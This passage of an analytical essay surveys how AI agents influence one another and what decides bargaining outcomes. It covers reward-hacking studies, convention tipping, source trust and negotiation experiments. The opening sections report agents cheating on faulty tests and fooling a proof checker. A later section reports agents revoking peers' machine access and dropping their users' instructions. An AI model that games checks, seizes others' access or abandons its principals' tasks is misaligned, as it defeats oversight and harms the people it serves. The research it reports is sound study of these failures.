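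Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of copying in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which labelled it as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

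In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. That 90-point gap probably overstates the cheat's influence, because Vaid did not choose which teams would contain a cheater, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt the next. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

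The 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view came largely from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when there was neither the sentence nor a cheat. Whoever writes the acceptance rule may therefore influence cheating as much as a teammate who cheats.

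Agents may copy a cheat in the record because it signals permission or because it gives them a ready-made solution, and both reasons seem to matter. Adding one line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Lone agents also cheated more after seeing a working cheat with no author's name on it (12 of 60, against 4 of 60 that saw no cheat), and attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no difference.

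Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, looked for the same effect in a more ordinary setting and found no copying. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a small codebase and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 200 times on a failing test that no honest code could pass. The agent never cheated. It also never removed the planted cheat in the 80 runs where the code contained it, perhaps because it respected the approval or just because it tends to leave alone whatever the task doesn't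 mention.

The choice of models may explain the disagreement. Mawer tested only Claude models, and the one Claude model in Vaid's study, Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model, since Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The precedents also differed. Vaid's agents saw a teammate's solution to the problem they were working on, while Mawer's saw a special case for a different input, with its approval noted in the code. Mawer emphasizes the acceptance rule, arguing that agents learn to cheat from what a system accepts. Running GPT-5.6 Luna in Mawer's codebase would help test whether the choice of models explains the disagreement. Zero cases in 80 runs is also compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 4%.

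Seeing peers do something and hearing them argue for it can have opposite effects on an agent. In Vaid's experiments, the cheat itself had a large effect, but a chat message from the cheater recommending it changed nothing. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a sharper contrast in a test by the security company Check Point, which placed one agent alongside ten scripted teammates. When teammates argued for opening a forbidden folder, the violation rate fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. When the agent saw eight teammates reverse course, the rate rose from 44% to 98%. The agent never gave a teammate as its reason in more than 400 violations, so an agent's explanation of its actions is poor evidence about who influenced it.

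### How many agents it takes to tip a group

Groups of agents often settle on a convention, such as quoting prices without delivery, that no single agent can change. We can measure a minority's power by finding the critical mass, which is the number of agents it takes to make the rest switch. The smaller the critical mass, the more power the minority has for its size.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used a naming game to measure how conventions spread among agents. In each round, two agents are drawn at random from a group, usually of 24, and each picks a name. They gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few rounds and doesn't know that it belongs to a group, yet the whole group soon settles on one name. Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that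 always used a different name, and looked for the smallest number of them that made everyone else adopt that name.

| Model | Group size | Agents needed to overturn the stronger name | Agents needed to overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

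The stronger name is the one that groups choose more often when they start from scratch, even though individual agents show no preference for it at first. This group tendency helps a minority that promotes the stronger name. In the Llama 3.1 groups, agents abandoned the weaker name even with no committed agents present, so a minority that pushed for the change would have been lucky, in Barry's sense, and would have had no power. In similar experiments with people, the critical mass was about 25%.

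Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, then measured the critical mass for every pair in a larger set of conventions. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could shift the group from one convention to another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. The critical mass also varied with group size until the groups became large. A figure like 25% therefore describes a particular pair of conventions in a particular group, and is not a general measure of how firmly the group holds its conventions.

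A direct test can also understate a minority's power. Flint and colleagues found that some groups that resisted a direct push would move to a third convention first and then to the target. Fewer than 10% of these two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route, but some allowed a change that no number of committed agents could bring about directly.

Critics of the naming-game results suggest that the models merely repeat what they learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups develop a bias even where individual agents start without one, and that small minorities can overturn a settled convention. The objection matters less for measuring power than it might seem, because five committed agents would still be enough to change what a Claude 3.5 Sonnet group does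 even if the agents had memorised the game.

### Which sources agents believe

Influence also depends on whether the receiver can tell good sources from bad ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a listening agent makes ten to fifteen choices, such as which route to take, and relies entirely on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate. The reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts what honest scouts have reported, but nobody warns the listener that any scout might be unreliable. When the rate of lying was set higher, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

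Anthropic compared each listener with two fixed rules. One trusts every report, and the other drops the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. A natural score is:

share of the gap closed = (listener's accuracy − accuracy of trusting everyone) / (accuracy of dropping the liar − accuracy of trusting everyone)

A score of 0 means the liar does as much damage as it would to a listener that believes everything, and a score of 1 means it does as little as the available evidence allows. Newer models scored higher.

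Another of Anthropic's experiments tested the opposite mistake. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual members held private facts that should have settled the vote for the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. Choosing at random would have been right 50% of the time, so the groups of other models did worse than they would have with no facts at all.

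These results don't by themselves show why the private facts had so little influence. The agent that held one may never have mentioned it, or the others may have heard it and still voted with the apparent consensus. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by making the agent state its fact and checking whether the votes change.

Anthropic argues that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. That seems right if the change applies equally to every source, but Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so an agent that judges each source better can improve on both. In the office-equipment market, B should discount A's claims about C and still listen when K alone reports that A's last delivery failed a safety check.

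### Welcome influence and domination

Much of the influence between agents is welcome. Smith and colleagues cite agents that correct each other or negotiate a deal that benefits both. Warnings also reduced cheating in one of Vaid's experiments, which had no acceptance labels. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but 12 after one honest teammate posted a warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled one.

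Agents can use the same channels to spread cheating and to warn against it. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared their results. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker, and others learned it from the shared library and private messages. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Other agents used the shared channels to warn their peers, file complaints and propose fixes. Cutting the agents off from each other would have stopped these warnings as well as the spread of cheating.

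Domination, by contrast, usually means power over others that they can't readily escape and that works against their interests or, for agents, their principals' interests. Harm to a principal isn't enough to show domination, because in any price negotiation A's gain is partly B's loss. It also helps to ask whether B would have made the same choice if it had known the facts and been free to refuse. Researchers can test this by replaying the interaction with one change. To test for deception, they add C's true delivery times to A's message and check whether B still picks A. To test for coercion, they remove A's threat but keep its arguments, and check whether B still agrees.

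Honest persuasion can also fail the test of interests. The research agents that drew a colleague off its assigned topic fabricated little, but whoever assigned the topic lost the work. Anthropic observed a subtler case when it gave three agents conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program in different languages. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents gave way gracefully, abandoning what their users had asked for because of a contest those users had not agreed to.

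In many other runs, one agent ended the dispute by revoking the others' access to the machine. This is closer to what people usually mean by domination, because the other agents had nothing left to decide.

Threats are harder to classify in a market, where some pressure is normal. A may warn B that it will sell its last forty desks to another buyer unless B orders by Friday. This pressures B to order sooner, as a threat would, but A is entitled to sell its desks to anyone. If A instead threatened to file a false complaint about B's owner, it would be threatening something it has no right to do. B might respond to both messages in the same way, so telling them apart requires knowing what each side is entitled to do if there is no deal, as well as measuring B's behaviour.

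## Bargaining power: the theory and what can be inferred from a deal

What each side would get without a deal also affects the price, and theories of bargaining start from it.

These theories use three quantities. The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. Suppose the desks are worth 500 to B's principal and cost A 400 to supply. A deal then creates a surplus of 100, which the price divides between the two sides. At a price of 450, each gains 50. The disagreement point is what each party gets if the negotiation fails. Here B could buy from C and gain 30, while A has no other buyer and would gain nothing. A party's bargaining weight is its share of the surplus left after subtracting both disagreement payoffs.

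Bargaining power can come from a good fallback, a high weight, or both. For simplicity, we assume in this example that K approves whatever B and A agree on and that M plays no part.

### The Nash solution

Economists long attributed the split to a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recount. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. The asymmetric version raises each gain to the power of that party's weight. If S is the surplus, u is what a party gets, d is its disagreement payoff and w is B's weight, the solution is to

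maximise (u_B − d_B)^w × (u_A − d_A)^(1 − w), where u_A + u_B = S

At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount from A to B leaves the product unchanged, which requires

w / (u_B − d_B) = (1 − w) / (u_A − d_A)

The two gains are therefore in the ratio w to 1 − w. Since they add up to S − d_A − d_B, B gets

u_B = d_B + w × (S − d_A − d_B)

With equal weights, B gets 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 65 and A gets 35, at a price of 435. If C leaves the market, B's disagreement payoff falls to zero and each side gets 50. This shifts 15 from B to A, although neither agent has become better or worse at bargaining. A study that ranked the agents by the prices they achieved would record this as a change in the agents.

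### Patience, the order of offers and deadlines

Nash's solution takes the weight as given. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) showed how the procedure itself can determine a share. Two parties take turns proposing a division, and whoever receives a proposal either accepts it or makes the next one. A discount factor expresses how much value a gain loses with each round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a gain one round from now is worth 90% of the same gain today.

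A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other party would get by refusing and waiting one round. Let x be the first proposer's share and y the share the other party would take if it were proposing. Then

1 − x = δ₂ × y and 1 − y = δ₁ × x

where δ₁ is the first proposer's discount factor and δ₂ the other party's. Solving for x gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁ × δ₂)

With discount factors of 0.9 for the proposer and 0.8 for the other party, the proposer's share x is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71. The parties agree in the first round, so neither loses anything to delay. The prospect of delay affects the split only because each side knows what the other would lose by waiting.

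Patience matters more than going first in this example. If the less patient party opens, it gets only 0.36, which leaves 0.64 for the more patient one. The more patient party therefore gains about 7 percentage points by opening. Osborne (2018) shows in the lecture slides *ECO2030* that when both parties are equally patient, the opener gets 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the discount factor. This share is 0.53 when δ is 0.9 and very close to half when δ is 0.99. In theory, then, agents that exchange offers in seconds should gain little from going first.

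When the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the opener's advantage disappears and only relative patience remains. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that the result is then an asymmetric Nash solution with weight

w₁ = r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

where r is the rate at which a party discounts the future. If the factors 0.9 and 0.8 apply to the same stretch of time, the patient party's weight is 0.68, whoever starts. So a bargaining weight need not reflect skill. If B's principal needs desks by Friday and A's can wait a month, B will have a low weight even if it negotiates perfectly.

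An agent's patience can also differ from its principal's. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) point out that the discount factor written into an agent's prompt is chosen separately from the real loss from delay. The patience they announced to their agents explained 90% of the variation in the split that their experimental design produced.

The form of the cost matters too. Suppose each round costs a fixed amount, such as the fee for another model call. In Rubinstein's theory, the opener then gets the whole surplus if its cost is lower than the other party's. If its cost is higher, it gets only an amount equal to the other party's cost for one round. A difference of a cent per round would decide who gets the 100. Real agents probably wouldn't bargain this way, but the case shows how much the theory's predictions depend on small details of the set-up.

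A deadline gives power to whoever makes the last offer before it, because the other side must then accept or get nothing. With the same factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the first proposer keeps everything if there is only one round. With two rounds, the other party makes the last offer and the first proposer's share drops to 0.20. With three rounds it is 0.92. The effect fades slowly as rounds are added. With ten rounds the share is 0.58, compared with 0.71 when there is no deadline. An experimenter who caps a negotiation at ten turns may therefore be giving one side an advantage.

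Rubinstein's result assumes that neither party can commit to an offer. A party that could commit to accepting nothing below 70 out of 100 would leave the other a choice between 30 and nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can rarely make such commitments believable. An operator can come closer to a believable commitment by giving its agent a limit that the agent has no authority to change. The limit helps only if the other side knows about it and believes it, and if both sides set a limit of 70, there is no deal.

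The result is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the parties can divide the surplus only into whole hundredths and their common discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein judged this case unusual, but it may be common among software agents, which lose almost nothing by waiting another round. Any division can also be an equilibrium when three reasonably patient parties must all agree, so the theory would make no single prediction if K could demand a fee for its approval.

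### The dispute over outside options

The calculation that gave B 65 treated C's offer as B's disagreement payoff, so every improvement in that offer helps B, even if B never buys from C. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that this approach was often naive. If B would get 50 from A without any other supplier, its threat to leave for a gain of 30 isn't credible, and A can ignore it. Under their outside-option principle, C's offer matters only if it is worth more to B than the deal B would otherwise get from A. A then has to match C's offer but need not exceed it. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the usual disagreement-payoff method.

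| B's gain from buying from C | B's gain from A if C's offer is the disagreement point | B's gain from A under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

The right reading depends on how talks can end. Suppose an outside event, such as the marketplace closing the session, may end them after any refusal, and B must then buy from C. Each refusal then risks leaving B with 30 and A with nothing. This makes A more eager to settle than B, so C's offer belongs in the disagreement point. Osborne shows that when the chance of a breakdown in any one round is small, the parties come close to splitting the difference, with 65 for B and 35 for A.

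The outside-option principle applies if talks end only when B chooses to leave, and B can leave only after rejecting an offer from A. A always has a last chance to improve its offer, and B won't give up a deal worth 50 for an outside option worth 30.

Benefits that B receives while the talks continue belong in the disagreement point. If B rents desks from C until it reaches an agreement with A, the rental makes it easier for B to wait, just as income during a strike makes it easier for a union to wait.

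The parties' reason for settling also affects the weights. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared impatience with the risk of breakdown and found that each requires a different disagreement point. The weights approach equality when the risk of breakdown dominates. When impatience dominates, the more patient party gets more weight, and the disagreement point is what the parties would get if they talked forever without agreeing. Deriving B's weight from its patience while also including C's offer in the disagreement point is therefore inconsistent, unless the talks could break down.

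Small changes in timing can mean that the model no longer predicts a single outcome. If B can leave right after A rejects its offer, B can present that offer as final, and there are equilibria in which A believes this and others in which A doesn't. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein associate this case with deals made quickly over the telephone, and chat between AI agents seems closer to that than to haggling in person.

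The principle can also fail if B's exit would benefit A. Suppose A has reserved the desks for B and could sell them elsewhere for a gain of 65 if B withdrew. B's exit would then give B 30 and A 65, which is nearly the whole 100. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* shows that B can then get less than it would with no outside option. With equal weights and a discount factor of 0.9, one equilibrium gives B 50 and another gives it 32.5. In the second, B would leave if A refused to improve its offer, but A would lose little from B's exit.

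An outside option can also hurt its holder when values are private. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who can't tell which buyers value the good highly. Buyers with low values can show this by delaying their replies, but that is harder when the seller may leave to sell on the open market. Buyers with high values are then less willing to accept at once, which leaves the seller worse off.

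All of this assumes that C's offer is fixed, but B may have to bargain with C as well. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study one party that can deal with either of two others. If B and A could create 100 together, and B and C could create 30, the principle predicts that B gets 50. But if B chooses whom to approach in each round and the parties are very patient, B can get anything from 50 to 100 in equilibrium. A may accept a bad price because it expects that, if it refuses, B will spend several fruitless rounds bargaining with C. If B's partner is instead chosen at random in each round, B can get only 50.

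Abreu and Manea restore the principle by ruling out two patterns of behaviour. In the first, a failed negotiation with a partner makes a later deal with that partner far more likely. An operator could look for this pattern in an agent's logs. In the second, B approaches a partner hoping that the talks will fail. Neither pattern arises if the agent behaves the same way in every round regardless of what happened before, but an agent that keeps the whole conversation in its context need not do so.

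The format of the market can matter as much as C's offer. Suppose B and C could create 60 together. If A and C make their offers to B at the same time, as in an auction, B gets about 60. If B must talk to one supplier at a time and can switch only on its own turn to make an offer, B gets about 50 from A, as though C didn't exist. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report both results for one seller facing two buyers.

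### One share, several explanations

Suppose B wins 60 of the 100. B could have bargained more skilfully, had a better fallback or gone first, and these explanations differ only in what would happen if something changed.

| Why B got 60 | If C leaves | If A proposes first | If A and B swap models |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's model bargains better (weight 0.6, no fallback) | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| B could gain 20 from C (20 + 0.5 × 80) | 50 | 60 | 60 |
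| C offers B a gain of 60 and A matches it | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| B proposes first and both discount factors are 2/3 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

None of these changes separates the two explanations that involve C, but the researcher can do so by improving C's offer by 10. B's gain will rise by 5 if C's offer is part of the disagreement point, and by 10 if A is matching C's offer.

Collecting more deals of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011), in *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, proved that any efficient pattern of sharing is consistent with a Nash solution if we know neither how the parties value their shares nor what their fallbacks are without a deal. For the theory to be testable, the value of each party's fallback must not depend on the size of the surplus, and each party must have at least one variable that affects only that party. We can also recover the fallbacks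 and valuations if, for each party, we have something that changes its fallback without changing what a deal is worth to it. C's price does this for B, and an offer from another buyer would do it for A.

Economists have to hope that a market supplies such variation, but someone testing agents can create it. If each unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it already has, we can rearrange the Nash formula as

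u_B = w × S + (1 − w) × d_B − w × d_A

With equal weights, B's gain should rise by 5 when the surplus or B's fallback rises by 10, and fall by 5 when A's fallback rises by 10. Each change gives a separate estimate of w. If the estimates differ, the formula doesn't describe these agents, and reporting a single bargaining weight would be misleading.

The bargaining weight inferred from a deal depends on how the parties are assumed to value money. Suppose that B values money by the square root of the amount, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. With a fallback of 30 and equal weights, the Nash solution gives B about 62, not 65. A researcher who assumed that every unit was worth the same would calculate B's weight as 0.46 and might conclude that B was the poorer negotiator.

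A party's bargaining skill may not be constant, even in a well-designed experiment. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) chose the first mover at random and held each game fixed, but a party's payout still rose by 13.7% on average when a simulated user took part on its side.

### Deals that fail

So far A and B have known each other's values. In practice, A doesn't know that the desks are worth 500 to B's principal, and B doesn't know that they cost A 400. Each may hold out for too much and lose a deal that would have benefited both. People often lose deals this way. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, a study of eBay, found that for the median product, 37% of negotiations failed even when the buyer valued the good more than the seller did, according to the 2025 paper.

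A weak bargainer can look strong if its gains are averaged only over completed deals. Suppose B handles 100 purchases, 60 easy ones with a surplus of 100 each and 40 hard ones with a surplus of 40 each. A good agent closes them all and wins half the surplus each time, for an average gain of 38 per deal. A poor agent wins 45 on each easy purchase and closes none of the hard ones. Anyone who saw only the completed deals would choose the poor agent, because it gains an average of 45 on those, even though it gains an average of only 27 over all 100 attempts.

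Larsen and Zhang (2022), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, built a measure that counts failed talks. It compares what a party gets with what it would get if one side could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer:

power = (G − G_other) / (G_own − G_other)

G is the party's average gain over all attempts, G_own is its average gain if it makes the only offer, and G_other is its average gain if the other side does. If both sides know each other's values, whoever makes the only offer takes the whole surplus, and the measure equals the bargaining weight.

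Larsen and Zhang applied it to 131,443 used cars that large sellers such as banks and rental companies offered to dealers. Each car went through an auction, and if the highest bid was below the seller's secret minimum price, the two sides could bargain. About a quarter of the cars went unsold. They estimated the buyers' power at 64% and the sellers' at 62%.

These figures add up to more than 100% because a single final offer also loses deals when values are private. A seller that could name one price would ask for a lot and lose some buyers who would have paid more than the car was worth to the seller. Both sides did better by bargaining than they would have if a coin toss had decided who made the only offer. A sum above 100% is therefore a sign that bargaining loses fewer good deals, which bargaining weights can't show because they always add up to 1.

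When car manufacturers were the sellers, their bargaining power was above 90% and the buyers' was 4%. More dealers compete for manufacturers' cars, which explains at least part of the difference. So this measure also combines a party's skill with its alternatives, and separating the two still requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

It also requires knowing what the goods are worth to each side. Larsen and Zhang estimated the buyers' values from their bids and the sellers' from their secret minimum prices. B's principal has no such data on A. It can calculate from a price of 435 that it gained 65, but not what share of the surplus that was. If the desks cost A 200, the surplus was 300 and B won less than a quarter of it.

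## What decides who gets the better deal when AI agents negotiate

A company that sees only the final price can't tell how well its agent bargained. Researchers who run their own negotiations can judge this better, because they can set what the goods are worth to each side, or at least replay the same trade with one thing changed. Several groups have done this with language-model agents, and they disagree about what matters most. Anthropic's experiments point to the strength of the model. Others point to which company made the model on each side, how patient each agent is, its manner, or what it knows about the other party. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group varied and held fixed.

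### A stronger model from the same provider

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what to trade and at what prices, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, and nobody could step in once trading began. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees exchanged real goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't know which one until the end.

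Anthropic then compared prices for the same item across the markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences are 12 or 13%. One broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same seller and buyer both times.

Models were assigned at random in the mixed markets, so differences between the employees' goods or instructions can't easily explain the gap. Selection might explain some of it, because only completed sales have a price. Anthropic warns that the figures may overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. A lab-grown ruby shows how this could happen. Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35, while Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Some of that gain came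 from competition between buyers, which gave the seller a better fallback, rather than from a higher bargaining weight. Opus's advantage would therefore probably shrink in a market with a single buyer.

Opus users also closed about two more deals each than Haiku users, probably by taking deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. Stronger agents don't seem to have increased the total number of trades. The four markets produced 782 deals, including 186 in the real all-Opus market. If the other all-Opus market produced about the same number, the two mixed markets averaged 205, so giving half the employees a weaker agent didn't reduce trade. The price advantage is also a loss for the other party. A stronger agent therefore helps its owner mostly while other people don't have one.

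Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices swapped books through AI agents. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* gives the main figures for the 201 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than one on Haiku. An agent told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 points higher than one that also had to help everyone leave with a book.

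These scores come from Claude's ranking of the books for each person. After a five-minute chat, that ranking agreed with the person's own on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. If that rate holds for the books that changed hands, 39 of every 100 trades that looked like improvements to an agent left the person with a book they liked less. Much of the 0.12 may therefore not have benefited the participants. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their participants, rather than because they traded badly.

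Earlier work on consumer purchases also found that the weaker agent loses, though by less. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match. In one of its examples, an agent paid $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500. That loss has little to do with the seller's power, since an agent that kept to its budget would have refused the price.

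### Buyers and sellers from different providers

Both of Anthropic's markets used only Anthropic's models. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In each negotiation, a supplier makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be about 80 units or about 40. They take turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and if they don't agree within ten rounds, both get nothing. When copies of one model played both sides, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

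A share from self-play is hard to interpret, because 70% could mean that Qwen buys well or that it sells badly. Cross-play, in which every model meets every other in each role, can separate the two. Liang and Xu ran it with the three providers' flagship models. The table gives the buyer's share in each pairing, with self-play on the diagonal. (The 59% follows from the 7-point swing they report when GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max change roles.)

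| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max won more than either rival against every seller, but as a seller it gave up more than either rival to every buyer. Its 91% in self-play therefore reflects both good buying and bad selling. Liang and Xu single out Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, where it averaged 67% as a buyer. That average includes purchases from Qwen, the easiest seller, which Qwen never faced in a mixed pairing, so the two models' averages are not directly comparable.

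Liang and Xu also conclude that bargaining power is relational, meaning that it depends on the opponent and isn't a fixed property of a model. Their numbers allow a simpler account:

buyer's share ≈ 61 + buyer's score + seller's score

The buyer's scores are −12 for GPT-5.2, +2 for Gemini and +10 for Qwen. The seller's scores, in the same order, are −10, −8 and +18, where a higher number means the seller gives more away. For Gemini buying from Qwen, this gives 61 + 2 + 18 = 81, and the real share was 79. All nine predicted shares are within about 3 points of the real ones. Fitting nine numbers with so many scores is a weak test, and a larger set of models might well not fit this pattern. For these three models, though, knowing how well each one buys and how well each one sells is enough to approximate the shares. A single ranking of "good negotiators" would fail because Qwen is the best buyer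 and the worst seller.

Within one provider's range, the stronger model did better in both roles. GPT-5-mini got 42% when it bought from a copy of itself, while GPT-5.2 got 52% from the same seller. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, GPT-5-mini got 35%. This agrees with Project Deal, which also compared a large and a small model from one company. A company choosing between two models from its current provider can therefore probably expect the stronger one to bargain better, but it can't assume this when comparing flagships from different providers.

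The other side's model mattered a great deal in that cross-play. Averaged over the three buyers, changing the seller moved the buyer's share by 28 points, while changing the buyer moved it by 21. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which 18 models each run a simulated online business, seems to contradict this. The share of the bargaining range that an agent kept varied by about 0.2 between models but only by 0.05 between types of supplier. However, the suppliers followed six behaviour templates written for the test, which may have been more alike than models from competing companies. Even so, a model's rank could change by up to thirteen places depending on the type of supplier.

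Weak models also accepted deals that lost money. Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse such deals. In self-play the flagship models always did, but across the oldest and weakest model from each provider, 19% of negotiations ended in a loss-making deal. For GPT-4o-mini the figure was 36%. In most of the loss-making self-play deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. When flagships from different providers met, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all of them with Qwen3-Max as the seller. The calculation of shares excludes loss-making deals, so it understates how much a weak agent can cost its principal.

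### Patience written into a prompt

Liang and Xu's finding that announced patience explained 90% of the variation in division comes from comparing it with only three other factors, namely the model's tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer. Patience, set by the announced discount factors, explained 14% of the variation between individual deals, and all four factors together explained 15%. The calculation left out the provider, which seems about as important as patience in this experiment. In self-play, the buyer's average share was 40% when the buyer was the impatient side and 71% when the seller was. It was 40% with OpenAI as the provider and 70% with Alibaba.

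The agents also responded less to patience than theory predicts. In the same two settings, perfectly rational parties would have given the buyer 13% and 91%. With the agents, the buyer's share changed in the predicted direction but only about two-fifths as much, and stayed closer to an even split. Who made the first offer had almost no effect.

In this experiment, both agents could read both discount factors in their prompts, but in the office-equipment market A can't read B's prompt. If B's operator sets B's discount factor to 0.9, A will respond to it only if B discloses it and A believes B, or if B visibly holds out for longer. Liang and Xu list undisclosed patience as an open question. A researcher could separate the effect of B's own patience from the effect of A's belief about it by giving B one discount factor and telling A another.

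An operator can also make its agent too patient. The agents took three rounds on average to reach deals that rational parties would have closed in 1.25. Liang and Xu calculated what a principal would earn if it actually lost 10% of the value with each round. For sellers, putting that figure in the prompt worked best on average with all nine models. For buyers, five of the nine models earned more when the prompt made them less patient than their principal, possibly because a patient buying agent keeps haggling after the extra gain no longer makes up for the delay. The experiment doesn't establish the reason.

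The differences between providers don't depend on how the agents talk. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the order of the three providers stayed the same. Removing language did change the results for some models. For example, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer in self-play rose from 42% to 51%.

### Friendly agents and ruthless ones

Some employees in Project Deal asked for an agent that would bargain hard, and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Items from the aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, too small to distinguish from chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. The employees chose these instructions themselves, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between models. The replays in Project Swap are better evidence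 and also showed a small effect.

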